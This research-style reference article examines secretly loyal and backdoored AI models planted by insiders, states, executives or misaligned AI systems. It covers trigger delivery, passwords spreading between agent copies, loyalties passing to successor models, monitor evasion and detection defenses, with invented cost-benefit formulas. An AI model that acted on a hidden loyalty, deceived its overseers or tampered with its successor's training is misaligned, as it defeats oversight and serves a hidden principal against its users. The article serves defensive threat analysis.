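A little evidence suggests that a model's intentions can be read from its internal activity. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe earlier work in which a tool that translates internal activity into words produced "secretly" and "trick" for a model disposed to write malicious code. But the researchers in that work were studying prompts that brought out the bad behavior. Reading a plan that a model considers and drops is harder, and Kwon himself calls the methods somewhat aspirational.

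False alarms could be a serious problem too. Any well-informed model asked about office chairs might have internal representations of the firms that sell them, and models without an implant also consider whether someone is testing them. An auditor would need to compare Tarnbrook with similar firms, and the suspect model with an earlier version of itself. The model might also learn to deliberate only in a few promising settings, which would leave fewer traces but make it miss more opportunities. Nobody has tested the idea on a loyalty, partly because no one has published a model whose loyalty is broad enough.

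### Evidence in the training data

If Kwon is right that a loyalty needs more poisoned data than a backdoor, the loyalty should be easier to catch in the data. He adds that each example used to train a loyalty may also reveal more. To produce a catastrophically loyal model, an attacker might have to include material that identifies the principal, shows when to act and when to stay hidden, and teaches the model to pass the loyalty on to its successors. A backdoor's data only has to contain the trigger and the payload. Kwon considers the argument about quantity stronger. A backdoor's data can also be revealing, since a payload that is a security flaw puts security flaws in the data.

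Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much poisoned text an attacker would have to submit if a filter removed 99.9% of it. To get through the 250 documents that were enough for a simple backdoor, the attacker would have to submit 250,000. They put this at about 287 million tokens, which is only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. If a loyalty needed 100 times as much data, the attacker would have to submit nearly 29 billion tokens, or 0.029% of the training set. Although that is still a small share, so much text about one principal would be difficult to produce and hide.

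The calculation assumes that the poisoned data goes through the filter. An insider may be able to add data after filtering, and would then need only the original 250 documents, or the equivalent for a loyalty. A record of who added which data, kept where the insider cannot alter it, may therefore be more useful than a better filter. Researchers have also passed preferences from one model to another through innocuous-looking data, so finding nothing suspicious in the data does not rule out an implant.

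A design that is hard to build may leave evidence outside the model. If an insider relies on the company's automated researchers to install a loyalty, as Banerjee expects, the insider must instruct them in plain language. The developer could then check logs of employees' conversations with AI systems for suspicious instructions, without understanding what the AI did next. This doesn't help against a senior person who can turn the logging off, and an insider who plants a simple backdoor may not need an AI's help.

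### When the auditors know how the implant was made

The table shows which design each defense is best suited to find. Several entries are based only on argument, because researchers have tested few of these methods on loyalties.

| Defense | Most likely to find | Most likely to miss | Tested on a loyalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated questioning | Constant tilt | Fixed favor, unlocked agent | Yes, on a mild pro-Russia preference and a narrow loyalty |
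| Testing a list of principals | Constant tilt, or a standing agent that does not recognize the test | Unlocked agent | Yes, on a narrow loyalty |
| Trigger reconstruction | Fixed favor | Standing agent | No |
| Probes | Fixed favor, at the moment it acts | Standing agent | No |
| Comparison before and after training | Any design that makes up a large part of the training data | A small implant in a large training stage | No, but tested on hostility toward one person |
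| Traces of deliberation | Standing agent | Fixed favor | No |
| Screening of training data | Loyalties with alarming examples | Implants with harmless-looking examples | Yes, on a narrow loyalty |

Auditors who know how an attacker works can do much better than these entries suggest. Banerjee proposes that defenders run the attacker's procedure themselves, study the marks it leaves on a model and then look for the same marks elsewhere. He thinks this is possible but not necessarily likely to work. Sheshadri and colleagues provide some support for it. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. The tool was much less useful on models that had learned from example conversations, so a defender who knew which method the attacker had used would know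 whether to rely on it.

That advantage is greatest against narrow designs. Defenders can build a fixed favor in an afternoon, try every tool on it and learn which ones work. They can do the same with a narrow loyalty, though to find one from outside they still have to suspect the right principal. Knowing the general method helps less when the secret is an arbitrary order code, because the insider can hide the code even if the method is public.

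Defenders have no comparable way to practice finding a full covert agenda. A developer could try to build a model with one for its auditors, and would learn something even if the attempt failed. Until someone builds such a model, the detection methods best suited to it remain untested, and an insider who planted a full agenda could not be sure that those methods would miss it.

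## What does it cost to depend on a trigger?

A backdoor that needs a secret phrase stays hidden during testing, but it also stays idle after release until someone uses the phrase. For the fixed favor to help Tarnbrook, someone has to get the order code into a customer's request when topping the shortlist matters, without making anyone wonder what the code is for.

### Getting the phrase to the model

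An insider who still works at the developer could put the trigger phrase in the system prompt and reach many customers at once. In the 2025 post *Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies*, Banerjee considers insiders who hide instructions there, and the same obstacles apply to a trigger. Different assistants may use different system prompts, so the insider might have to alter several. Colleagues may overwrite the change without knowing what it was. Banerjee also recommends letting safety testers read both the prompt and its change log. The Grok incident of May 2025 suggests that such an edit can be short-lived, since xAI announced the unauthorized change a day after the odd answers began. However, that edit affected people all over X, and a dormant phrase would attract much less attention.

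An insider without access to the prompt has to get the phrase into something that a customer's model reads. Satoshi Matsuoka of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists emails, documents, web pages, tool results and messages from other AI agents as possible carriers. Anyone can send an email, but the customer's agent has to open it and have permission to do whatever the payload requires. Matsuoka notes that a genuine backdoor may stay inert indefinitely if no trigger arrives, or if a control outside the model blocks the action. If a company denies its agents the power to delete files, no trigger phrase can make them do so, even one nobody has discovered.

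A state may be able to use insiders at its targets to deliver the trigger phrase. Banerjee and Aarne suppose that Chinese intelligence has insiders at tens to hundreds of Western companies and agencies, who could add the phrase to files that a coding agent will later read. A disgruntled engineer at one AI company has no such network. Each accomplice may also get caught or talk, and a file's version history normally shows who added the phrase and when.

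In a post on The Substrate, a newsletter from the think tank IAPS, Banerjee argues that obscure trigger phrases are easier to hide but less dangerous, because the backdoor affects only code that contains the phrase. He sees a use for them in targeted attacks on important codebases that the attackers have already penetrated. But someone who can already write to a codebase could often insert a flaw directly. The implant gives them no new access, though it adds some cover, since its flaws look like an AI's ordinary mistakes, and it can keep producing new ones.

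### Anyone who learns the phrase can use it

Matsuoka notes that one person may plant an implant, another may trigger it and a third may benefit. Someone may discover or obtain the trigger long after the implant is planted, so he treats the trigger's secrecy as an assumption that can fail at any time.

If an insider's secret password leaked, the principal's rivals could use it and the developer could find out about it. Something similar happened with Grok 4. According to Banerjee's post, xAI trained the model on posts from X that were full of Pliny the Liberator's jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Afterward, a short tag containing his name was enough to remove the safeguards. Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this. Once the tag was public, anyone could use it, and xAI could find out about it as easily as anyone else.

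Each use of the trigger phrase also risks exposing it. If a triggered model does something harmful and the developer keeps logs, investigators have both the input and the harmful output. They can find the phrase by rerunning the request with parts removed until the behavior stops, then search the logs for other requests that contained it, which may lead them to whoever sent those requests. Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* that tracing one loyalty to its attacker can stop that attacker from trying again, since a company can fire an employee and revoke their access, though a foreign state is harder to shut out.

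The training data can also reveal the phrase. Banerjee suggests in the Substrate post that a developer with tamper-proof records could run its whole training set through the finished model and watch for misbehavior. The poisoned examples normally contain the phrase, so they should set off the backdoor and expose the trigger. The check would take a lot of computing, and the developer may need to know roughly what misbehavior to look for. It could also miss a trigger that the model learned by generalizing and that never appeared in the data, as in some of the experiments by Betley and colleagues.

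### Payloads that age

The insider picks a backdoor's payload months or years before anyone uses it. By then the customer may have replaced shortlists with sealed bids, so first place on a list no longer matters, or Tarnbrook may have merged with a rival whose chairs it would now rather sell. The assistant can't adapt, because it learned an action without a reason for it. A planted security flaw also becomes outdated if customers switch to different software or their scanners start to catch it. The trigger can go out of date too, for example when a customer redesigns its order codes.

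Kwon observes in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that the threat from a backdoor is also limited to what the compromised model can do while it is in service. Even before the developer retires the model, routine training may weaken the backdoor, as it did in the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues tested. An insider who has left the company may not know which model is running or whether the phrase still works. The only way to find out is to send the phrase, which requires another delivery and adds another entry to the logs.

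A payload stays useful longer if it leaves the choice of action until later. A password that removes safeguards lets the person typing it ask for whatever is useful that day, and the unlocked agent can work out what Tarnbrook needs now. Both still work only if the trigger reaches the model.

### Conditions that occur without help

An insider can avoid having to deliver the trigger by choosing a condition that arises in ordinary use. For example, what users reveal about their own political views activates the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained. Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes dates, languages, places, kinds of organization and the particular tools an agent has. With conditions like these, the insider needs no accomplice or continuing access.

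The drawback is that natural conditions come up more often, including in tests. If a condition occurs in a share q of conversations, then:

chance that n random tests meet the condition = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

expected activations in N conversations = N × q × activation rate

A larger q makes the implant more useful but also easier to detect. The table assumes 10,000 random tests, ten million real conversations, and an implant that always acts when its condition is present.

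| How often the condition occurs | Chance that the tests meet it | Activations in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 conversations | practically certain | about 3.3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | practically certain | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 0.1% | 1 |

Customers use a model far more than testers do, so a condition can be rare enough for random tests to miss and still occur a hundred times in deployment. Defenders can't list every possible phrase, but they can do better than random testing by writing test cases for hospitals, ministries and banks in a dozen languages, and by setting the date in a test to next year. Matsuoka cautions that conditions may combine and may depend on the tools around the model, so tests in a plain chat window don't show how the same model behaves inside an agent.

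A trigger that is rare overall may be present in every request from the people it targets. If the assistant favors Tarnbrook whenever the buyer is a hospital, a tester may see few hospital requests, but a hospital's purchasing department will get the biased behavior every time and may notice that its chairs always come from one firm. The insider doesn't have to deliver a date trigger, but it would start the misbehavior in every copy of the model on the same day. If the developer retires the model before that day, the implant never activates.

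Banerjee's post opens with a scenario in which a coding agent sabotages American software, a trigger that would be met very often. He calls such a backdoor "trigger-happy" and thinks it quite plausible that someone would have uncovered it in testing before release. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar concession in a footnote to their version of the scenario. They suggest that the attackers might use a passphrase instead, which brings back the problem of delivering it, or require two conditions at once, which leaves fewer victims.

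His doubt is less convincing because the planted flaws in the scenario are subtle and rare enough to fall within the normal range for AI-written code. A tester who saw one would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. To expose the backdoor, the tester would have to give the agent the same programming tasks with and without signs of an American project and compare the results.

Suppose the agent normally leaves a flaw in 5% of tasks. If the implant raised this to 10% for American code, a tester would need about 430 tasks with American code and 430 with other code for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If it raised the rate only to 6%, the tester would need about 8,100 of each. A developer could run either test, if someone thinks to make the comparison and can reliably count subtle flaws. Banerjee's doubt is well founded for a crude version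 of the attack, but less so for attackers who settle for a small effect.

### What a model gains by acting unprompted

The standing agent doesn't need a trigger phrase or a particular kind of customer. Kwon describes a model that might act in one situation and hold back in another, depending on the risk of detection and what would help its principal. The assistant could wait for a day when Tarnbrook's quote is almost the best, so that a small push decides the order and needs little explanation. It could also use events that no insider foresaw. If a flood closed a rival's factory, the assistant could bring up delivery times in every comparison without saying anything false.

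A model with a full covert agenda needs no message from the insider. Closing off private channels makes it harder to deliver a trigger phrase, but does much less to hinder this kind of model. The insider can leave the company without later sending a trigger that could link them to the model's actions, but they cannot call the model off.

Monitoring limits these gains. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues write that robust monitoring can restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. Many small favors might be enough for a seller of office furniture, but not for someone who wants to seize power. Banerjee expects a loyal model to behave well for a long time, until it has the leverage to entrench its principal. The developer may replace the model before then.

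### Passing a loyalty to the next model

*Propagation* is the passing of a loyalty from one model to its successors. Kwon considers it almost always necessary for an attacker aiming at a future in which AI systems hold substantial power. The model an insider can corrupt today probably won't be the one in use when the stakes are highest, so the loyalty has to carry over to later models. The exception is a model capable and independent enough to act decisively by itself, but Kwon expects attackers to plant loyalties before models reach that level.

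In his 2025 post, Banerjee imagines three models built a year apart. The first can't reliably plant a loyalty in its successor, the second barely can, and the third can do it easily. An attacker who starts with the first model has to plant the loyalty again a year later and risk discovery a second time. The second model could corrupt the third without necessarily implicating the attacker, but it would probably need a lot of time and computing power to work out how, which someone might notice. Banerjee therefore expects an attacker to wait for a model like the third.

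An insider who relies on a backdoor must plant it again in each new model. If each planting carried an independent 20% risk of discovery, the chance of being discovered at least once in five plantings would be about 67%.

Propagation also exposes the loyal model. Kwon argues that such a model can help its principal in countless unpredictable ways, but that it can't pass on its loyalty without touching the process that produces the next model. He names four places to watch:

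- the data that will train the successor;
- decisions about the successor's architecture and development;
- the weights and saved checkpoints;
- the system prompts, written principles and reinforcement learning that shape the successor's behavior.

Kwon suggests giving an artificially loyal model access to a simulated development process to see what it tries. Banerjee recommends that independent teams sign off on any new main model, with a permanent record of the approval.

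These places are few but busy. AI agents at the leading companies already generate and filter training data, so a loyal model's interference would be mixed in with a great deal of legitimate work. Kwon also warns that monitoring helps only if the monitors are trustworthy, and a loyalty that has partly spread may already have reached them. An insider could also corrupt the monitors directly. Kwon and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a classifier of the kind that screens a model's conversations, with so little loss of robustness that testers could miss the backdoor. Banerjee adds that future models may learn continuously instead of being replaced. A loyalty planted early could then persist as the model became more capable, without needing to corrupt a successor.

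A loyalty also tends to be limited to one company's models. Banerjee argues that a government could have models from several developers check one another's work, because a single attacker is unlikely to have compromised them all. But he thinks one company will probably pull ahead of the rest, which would leave no equally capable model to check that company's models.

A backdoor can sometimes pass to a successor through distillation, in which developers train a new model on an older one's outputs, even if nobody tries to pass it on. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a backdoor that affected refusals passed weakly or not at all when the new model learned from the older one's ordinary text. It could pass substantially when the new model learned from all the probabilities the older one gave to possible next tokens.

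In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a model to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name, then trained a second copy of the same base model on number sequences the first had produced. The second model answered in French on up to 17% of prompts with female names from the first model's training, and on none of the prompts with male names or no name. It also answered in French on about 20% of prompts with female names outside that training. When the second model learned only from sampled text, French answers first appeared after about 3.4 million training examples, compared with a data set of 90,000 when it learned from full probabilities.

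An insider could hardly rely on a backdoor passing to a successor through the compromised model's outputs. A successor often starts from new pretraining, so it no longer shares a base model with the compromised one, and an activation rate of about 20% is low if the phrase will reach the model only once. Still, a developer that discovers a backdoor should also check any model trained on the compromised model's outputs.

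### A password that spreads between running copies

The password is much easier to deliver if running copies pass it to one another, as in the second attack in Davidson's Forethought research note. Banerjee's Substrate post extends the idea beyond the company, to an economy in which millions of agents built on the same model exchange messages.

Whether a password keeps spreading depends on how many new copies each active copy reaches before someone stops it. Matsuoka illustrates this with invented numbers for two groups of agents. Networked agents can write to shared memory or send messages, while more isolated agents read some of the networked agents' output. The table shows how many new agents of each kind one active agent compromises on average.

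| Source | New networked agents | New isolated agents |
|---|---|---|
| One networked agent | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| One isolated agent | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within either group alone, each active agent compromises fewer than one other, so the spread would die out. But networked agents also compromise isolated ones, which compromise networked ones in turn. If a and d are the rates within the groups and b and c are the rates between them, and both a and d are below 1, the spread sustains itself when:

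b × c > (1 − a) × (1 − d)

Here the left side is 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 and the right side is 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375. The number of newly compromised agents grows by about 9% per round and doubles roughly every eight rounds. In a second example, Matsuoka assumes that defenders isolate messages, quarantine imported material and remove compromised agents faster. The growth factor then falls from 1.09 to 0.38, and the spread dies out. A defender who measured only the spread within each group would have missed the danger in the first example.

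Copies that spread the password have to put it where other copies will read it, so a monitor could notice the same odd text recurring in messages, files or notes. Blocking messages between agents would not stop an insider from sending the password to many copies at once in a shared document. Matsuoka's analysis implies that defenders should close both routes or put an independent check on harmful actions. He found no public record, up to early August 2026, of an attack that went from a dormant implant to large-scale destruction.

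Davidson suggests other defenses against passwords as research questions. A company could trust a suspect model's outputs while the password is absent. It could also plant several passwords of its own and train them all out, hoping to remove the insider's too, though removing known passwords may not remove an unknown one. Or it could train in a master password that overrides the others and include it whenever the model runs. None of these defenses would work against a standing agent, which has no password to remove and no period when its outputs are safe to trust.

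## Which design would an insider choose?

An insider choosing between the fixed favor and the standing agent has to weigh the drawback of depending on a trigger against the other risks. The training may not work, an auditor may find the implant, or a customer may notice it a year later. A short formula can combine these probabilities. The formula is this reference's own illustration, not a published model, and its input numbers are invented.

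### A rough calculation

value to the insider = I × A × S × T × V − (1 − A × S) × L

- I is the chance that the implant works as the insider intended.
- A is the chance that it passes the developer's checks before release.
- S is the chance that nobody discovers it in use.
- T is the chance that its occasion arises. For the fixed favor, this means that the order code reaches a request that matters.
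- V is the payoff if the implant succeeds.
- L is the insider's loss if someone exposes it.

The insider gains only if all four conditions hold, so the formula multiplies their probabilities. The insider bears the loss if someone finds the implant before or after release, which has probability 1 − A × S.

S falls as more people use the model. Suppose an implant does something suspicious in a share f of N uses, and someone traces a share d of those acts back to it. The expected number of traced acts is f × d × N. If the acts are independent, the chance that there are none is:

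S ≈ e^(−f × d × N)

Suppose a model is used ten million times and d, the chance that people trace any one suspicious act, is 1%. A standing agent that acts suspiciously once in 100,000 uses does so 100 times. People trace one of those acts on average, so S, the chance that they trace none, is 37%. A fixed favor that produces a suspicious act once in ten million uses does so only once, so S is 99%.

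| | I | A | S | T | Value to the insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed favor | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.169V − 0.109L |
| Standing agent | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.130V − 0.741L |

The other inputs are loosely based on the evidence. Simple backdoors are easy to install and ordinary tests rarely find them, so the fixed favor gets high values for I and A. Nobody has published a working standing agent, so giving it an I of 0.5 is generous. The standing agent's T is 1 because it needs no trigger.

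The two designs differ little in expected payoff but a great deal in expected loss. The fixed favor is worth planting if the payoff is at least about two-thirds of the loss, while the standing agent is worth planting only if the payoff is nearly six times the loss. If the order code is only half as likely to arrive, the fixed favor's payoff term drops to 0.085V. If V is the same for both designs, the standing agent then becomes the better choice, but only if the insider ignores the loss. This switch happens at a T of about 15%.

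The payoffs are unlikely to be equal, however. Suppose success with the fixed favor is worth $1 million and exposure would cost the insider the same amount. The fixed favor then has an expected value of about $60,000. A standing agent could win many contracts for Tarnbrook instead of one, but its payoff from success would have to reach about $6.2 million to match that expected value.

The formula assumes that exposure eliminates the whole payoff. This fits someone trying to seize power, who gains little from a plot that fails halfway, better than it fits a furniture seller, since Tarnbrook would probably keep much of the money from chairs it had already sold. If the payoff builds up evenly over the ten million uses, the standing agent collects about 63% of it on average before anyone traces the agent, and its payoff term rises to 0.221V. That is higher than the fixed favor's payoff term,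 though the standing agent's loss term stays at 0.741L.

The formula also includes the risk of exposure in use even if the implant never took hold. If a failed standing agent behaved exactly like an ordinary model, its chance of exposure would be about 52% instead of 74%. But failed training can also leave a model that misbehaves in some other way, as the models trained on insecure code did, so the higher figure may be more accurate.

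### What each defense changes

I and T affect only the payoff, while A and S also affect the loss, so a defense that exposes implants both lowers the insider's payoff and raises the loss. Banerjee and Aarne group defenses into four approaches: securing the infrastructure that trains and serves a model, auditing the training data, auditing the model, and *AI control*, which means restricting and monitoring a deployed model on the assumption that someone may have compromised it. The table shows how some of these defenses would affect the invented example.

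| Defense | Term it changes | Fixed favor | Standing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of those below | | 0.169V − 0.109L | 0.130V − 0.741L |
| Later training that halves the chance that the implant works | I | 0.085V − 0.109L | 0.065V − 0.741L |
| Audits that halve the chance of passing | A | 0.085V − 0.555L | 0.065V − 0.871L |
| Controls that halve the chance that the code arrives | T | 0.085V − 0.109L | no change |
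| Monitoring that traces 5% of suspicious acts instead of 1% | S, through d | 0.163V − 0.144L | 0.002V − 0.995L |
| Withholding permissions that the payload needs | V | smaller V | smaller V |
| Records that identify who tampered | L | larger L | larger L |

Better monitoring nearly eliminates the standing agent's payoff but barely affects the fixed favor's. A developer that improved only its monitoring would therefore push a rational insider toward triggers. Better audits, by contrast, multiply the fixed favor's expected loss by five, but only if they are of a kind that can find it.

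If Microsoft's trigger scanner caught fixed favors as often as it caught fixed-output backdoors in Microsoft's tests, 36 times in 41, A would fall from 0.9 to about 0.11, and the payoff would have to be more than 40 times the loss. An insider who knew about the scanner might switch to a condition that is not a fixed phrase. Varying only the payload might not be enough to avoid detection, since according to AI News the scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the backdoored models that wrote vulnerable code.

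Some of the measures Banerjee and Aarne recommend change several terms at once. Requiring two people to approve every change to a data set makes it harder for a lone insider to install anything, and the approval record helps investigators find anyone who does. They suggest planting known bad samples that the data filters should catch, because a sample that gets through may mean someone has tampered with the filters. They admit that many such measures slow researchers down, which makes companies reluctant to adopt them.

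An implant can also raise L by revealing whom it serves. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a loyalty's specific principal as a foothold for defenders. An auditor who discovers that an assistant favors Tarnbrook knows where to start asking questions, whereas a password that only removes safeguards doesn't identify a beneficiary.

### Four kinds of insider

A lone engineer has the most to lose relative to the likely payoff. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. Employees who train models have hands-on access to data and weights, and their work attracts less attention than an executive's decisions. But they risk prison, though it is unclear how large that risk is. The US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. Otherwise, prosecutors would probably rely on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act,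 which to Banerjee and Aarne's knowledge no court has applied to an employee who subverted a model through legitimate access.

Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that money motivates many such attacks, since ransomware and data theft pay better for less effort. An engineer paid by a furniture company is therefore a less likely attacker than one with a grievance or a political cause. An aggrieved or politically motivated engineer would have few allies and perhaps a short stay at the company, and so would probably choose a narrow design that needs nobody else's help. One example is a password that removes safeguards, which the engineer can type personally. Its T is close to 1, and its low V may matter less to someone who wants to embarrass an employer than to someone who wants power.

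A state's recruit can draw on far more help. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the likeliest attackers on the integrity of AI systems, because they have the motive, the money and a record of sabotaging industrial control systems. In its 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought also considers it likely that major rivals will have insiders in each other's leading AI projects. It argues that a few insiders could accomplish a lot if their country supported them with hacking and with research on how to plant loyalties.

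State support raises both I and T. If accomplices at the targets raised T to 0.5, the fixed favor would be worth 0.423V − 0.109L, and its payoff term would be more than three times the standing agent's. L also differs, because the recruit faces prison while the government giving the orders faces diplomatic damage and possible retaliation. A government may therefore accept risks that the recruit would refuse. It can also run several recruits with different designs, so discovering one implant would not show that a developer was safe.

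An executive can change almost every term. Banerjee and Aarne note that senior leaders can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence internal reviews. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as evidence that leaders without oversight can do great damage. Suppose an executive has the company's AI researchers do the work, which raises I for the standing agent to 0.8. Influence over the audits raises A to 0.95, and control over monitoring cuts d to 0.1%. The standing agent is then worth 0.688V − 0.140L. Its payoff term is five times as large as before, and its loss term is less than a fifth as large.

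Forethought's report names an executive at a leading AI project as the person a secretly loyal AI would most likely serve. A chief executive could direct an AI workforce to build in this loyalty without any human employee knowing. Outside auditors might miss it because their AI tools are weaker than the company's, or because the company gives them too little access to the model and its data.

An executive may not need an implant at first. In one of the report's scenarios, a company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would hurt productivity. The AI engineers would later obey an order to make the next generation secretly loyal, if no law forbids it. The company does the initial training openly, so an audit for hidden behavior at that stage would find nothing.

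The last kind of insider is an AI system that tampers with the training of its successor. It is an insider only by analogy, but Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers. The worst they expect for such a system is retraining, modification or retirement. A developer that replaces its models every few months will do much of that anyway, so L may be low. A fixed trigger would be of little use to the system, because it will probably be out of service by the time its successor is running. It would do better to pass on a goal, which means choosing the standing agent.

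Its weaknesses are likely to be I and the chance that another system reports it. Forethought argues that the first loyalty is the hardest to plant because other models may detect and oppose it. Once loyal models work throughout the development process, they would help plant the next one. Developers can make that first step harder by having models with different origins check one another, and people are also most likely to be watching at that step.

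### Designs between the extremes

The fixed favor and the standing agent are at opposite corners of the diagram, and an insider could do better with something in between. One candidate is an assistant that favors Tarnbrook whenever the buyer is a hospital. Another is the unlocked agent, which works for Tarnbrook by any means once it sees the order code. Both have an S of 0.90 in the table, which corresponds to about one suspicious act in a million uses.

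| | I | A | S | T | Value to the insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favor for every hospital | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.504V − 0.28L |
| Unlocked agent, code reaches few copies | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.081V − 0.19L |
| Unlocked agent, code spreads | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.324V − 0.19L |

The hospital design does well because hospitals supply the trigger themselves. Its I of 0.7 is taken from the activation rate that Lamerton and Roger measured for their loyalty, which also responds to a kind of user. At equal V, it beats the fixed favor whenever the fixed favor is worth planting at all. But if the loss from exposure equals the payoff, this advantage disappears once A falls below about 0.7. A developer could lower A that far by testing the assistant separately with hospitals, schools, ministries and other kinds of customer, which takes much less work than searching for an arbitrary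 phrase.

Tests of the model's internals may help less. In the post on their research agenda for Forethought, Kwon and colleagues warn that a narrow loyalty may rest on a direct statistical association between a trigger and a behavior. Such a loyalty may leave a fainter trace inside the model than a loyalty that works through a general attachment to the principal. If so, A could stay fairly high for narrow loyalties even when auditors can access the weights.

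The unlocked agent behaves normally during audits, like a backdoor, and once unlocked it can do anything the standing agent can, so its V should be as large. The insider also decides when the suspicious acts begin. If the loyalty is active for only the last month of a model's service, monitors have a month to notice it, whereas they would have the whole period to notice a standing agent. The design is worth much less if the code reaches few copies, so an executive who controls the system prompt is better placed to use it than an engineer who has left the company.

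People disagree about how hard the unlocked agent is to install. The reader who argued with Kwon under *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* expects that a small amount of data could tie an innocent-looking cue to a hidden agenda, because models already know how people with hidden agendas behave. In that case, the agent's I would be close to a backdoor's. With an I of 0.9 and a code that spreads, the design would be worth 0.583V − 0.19L, the best result so far for an insider without an executive's powers. If Kwon is right that a loyal disposition is hard to instill, I could be far below 0.5. The experiments with triggered misalignment give the reader's view some support, since a trigger did control a broad range of bad behavior, but that behavior served nobody's goal.

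In his research note for Forethought, Davidson bases his advice on the defenses an attacker would face. He recommends that test attackers start with the safeguard-removing password only if the company tracks its training data. If the company audits its models but does not track its data, he recommends starting with the password-triggered loyalty, which he calls concerning but very hard for audits to catch.

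He expects that companies will more likely than not track all their data by the time such attacks could be catastrophic, since capable AI could speed up the engineering. They are least likely to have done so if superhuman AI arrives within a few years. He would therefore put about 55% of additional research effort into cases where companies don't track their data, 40% into cases where they do, and 5% into cases where they don't even prevent model swaps, since machine-learning research can do little to help there. His note suggests that the unlocked agent, which is absent from the experimental literature, deserves more attention.

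### What researchers have shown in practice

The implants that researchers have shown taking harmful actions in their users' systems are narrow. In November 2026, Microsoft published a demonstration called Lazarus. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. According to the researchers, quoted in Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* (2026), the agent "passes all evaluations" and then runs an attacker's command when the trigger appears. The trigger can be as ordinary as a change of date, which nobody has to deliver.

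The method needs no retraining, so it leaves no poisoned data for a monitor to find, but it does require the ability to change the stored weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, which exposes the models a company builds as well as those it downloads. An insider may already have this access. If so, I is probably high, and screening the training data does not affect A.

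Comparing the weights with the originals helps much more. Legitimate fine-tuning changes a model's weights broadly, while an implant of this kind tends to make large changes in a few places. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the edits when asked to look, although reliable detection required the unmodified weights. The developer therefore has to keep the original copy where no single employee can alter it. Microsoft also advises companies to give agents few permissions, run the code they generate in isolation and require human approval for high-impact actions. These measures reduce V even if the implant goes undetected.

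Two other results suggest different answers to how hard it is to install a backdoor in an agent by training. *Kerkoporta* (2026) reports that coding agents require a more complex attack than chat models do, and predicts that attacks will get easier as agents and open-weight models improve. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action can survive ordinary post-training when the attacker poisoned only the pretraining data, and finds that some forms of poisoned text work much better than others. An attacker who can poison public data may therefore not need an insider, though an insider could still learn which data the company's filters let through.

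Poisoned data sets and checkpoints can also let attackers into a company through its suppliers, as Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft warned two days after the Lazarus announcement. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, explains why this route is attractive. Training is so expensive that developers share and reuse models, so an attacker who compromises one popular model can reach many users. A lone engineer at a company whose models others build on can therefore have a larger V than the company's own customer list suggests.

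Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. That is some reassurance about the recent past, but a successful backdoor goes unnoticed, so the absence of known cases is stronger evidence about crude implants than about careful ones. Neither of the two best-known incidents in commercial models was an insider's implant. Pliny's text in DeepSeek's training data came from outside the company, and the unauthorized Grok edit of May 2025 changed instructions instead of weights.

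### The likeliest design and the most harmful one

An insider acting in late 2026 would most likely choose a narrow implant. The methods work, a single person can use some of them, and the loss term is small. The insider most likely to try is probably a state's recruit, who has help with delivery and does not decide how much risk to take. This judgment rests on both the evidence and the invented numbers, and it would change if installing a goal turned out to be easier than it looks.

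Banerjee, by contrast, worries most about the broader designs and about attacks by company leaders or states, and he expects attackers to wait until AI can do AI research. Waiting makes sense in the formula too. Suppose automated research raises I for the standing agent from 0.5 to 0.9, and the insider has a 30% chance of still having the right access by then. If the insider ignores the loss, waiting beats planting the fixed favor today as long as the standing agent's payoff is at least about two and a half times the fixed favor's.

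The calculation depends heavily on whether the insider keeps access. If the chance of that is 5%, waiting makes sense only if its payoff is more than 14 times as large. Many engineers could lose their access because of automation, but Banerjee expects senior executives and technical leads to be among the last people it replaces. His prediction that attackers will wait therefore fits executives well but not junior staff. States fall in between because they can recruit a new insider.

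People who expect to gain the most by waiting have the most reason not to plant a backdoor now. If an executive's narrow implant were discovered in 2026, the executive would lose their job and the chance to corrupt a much more powerful model later. L should include that lost chance. If senior people plant no implants today, that would therefore be weak evidence that they will not try later.

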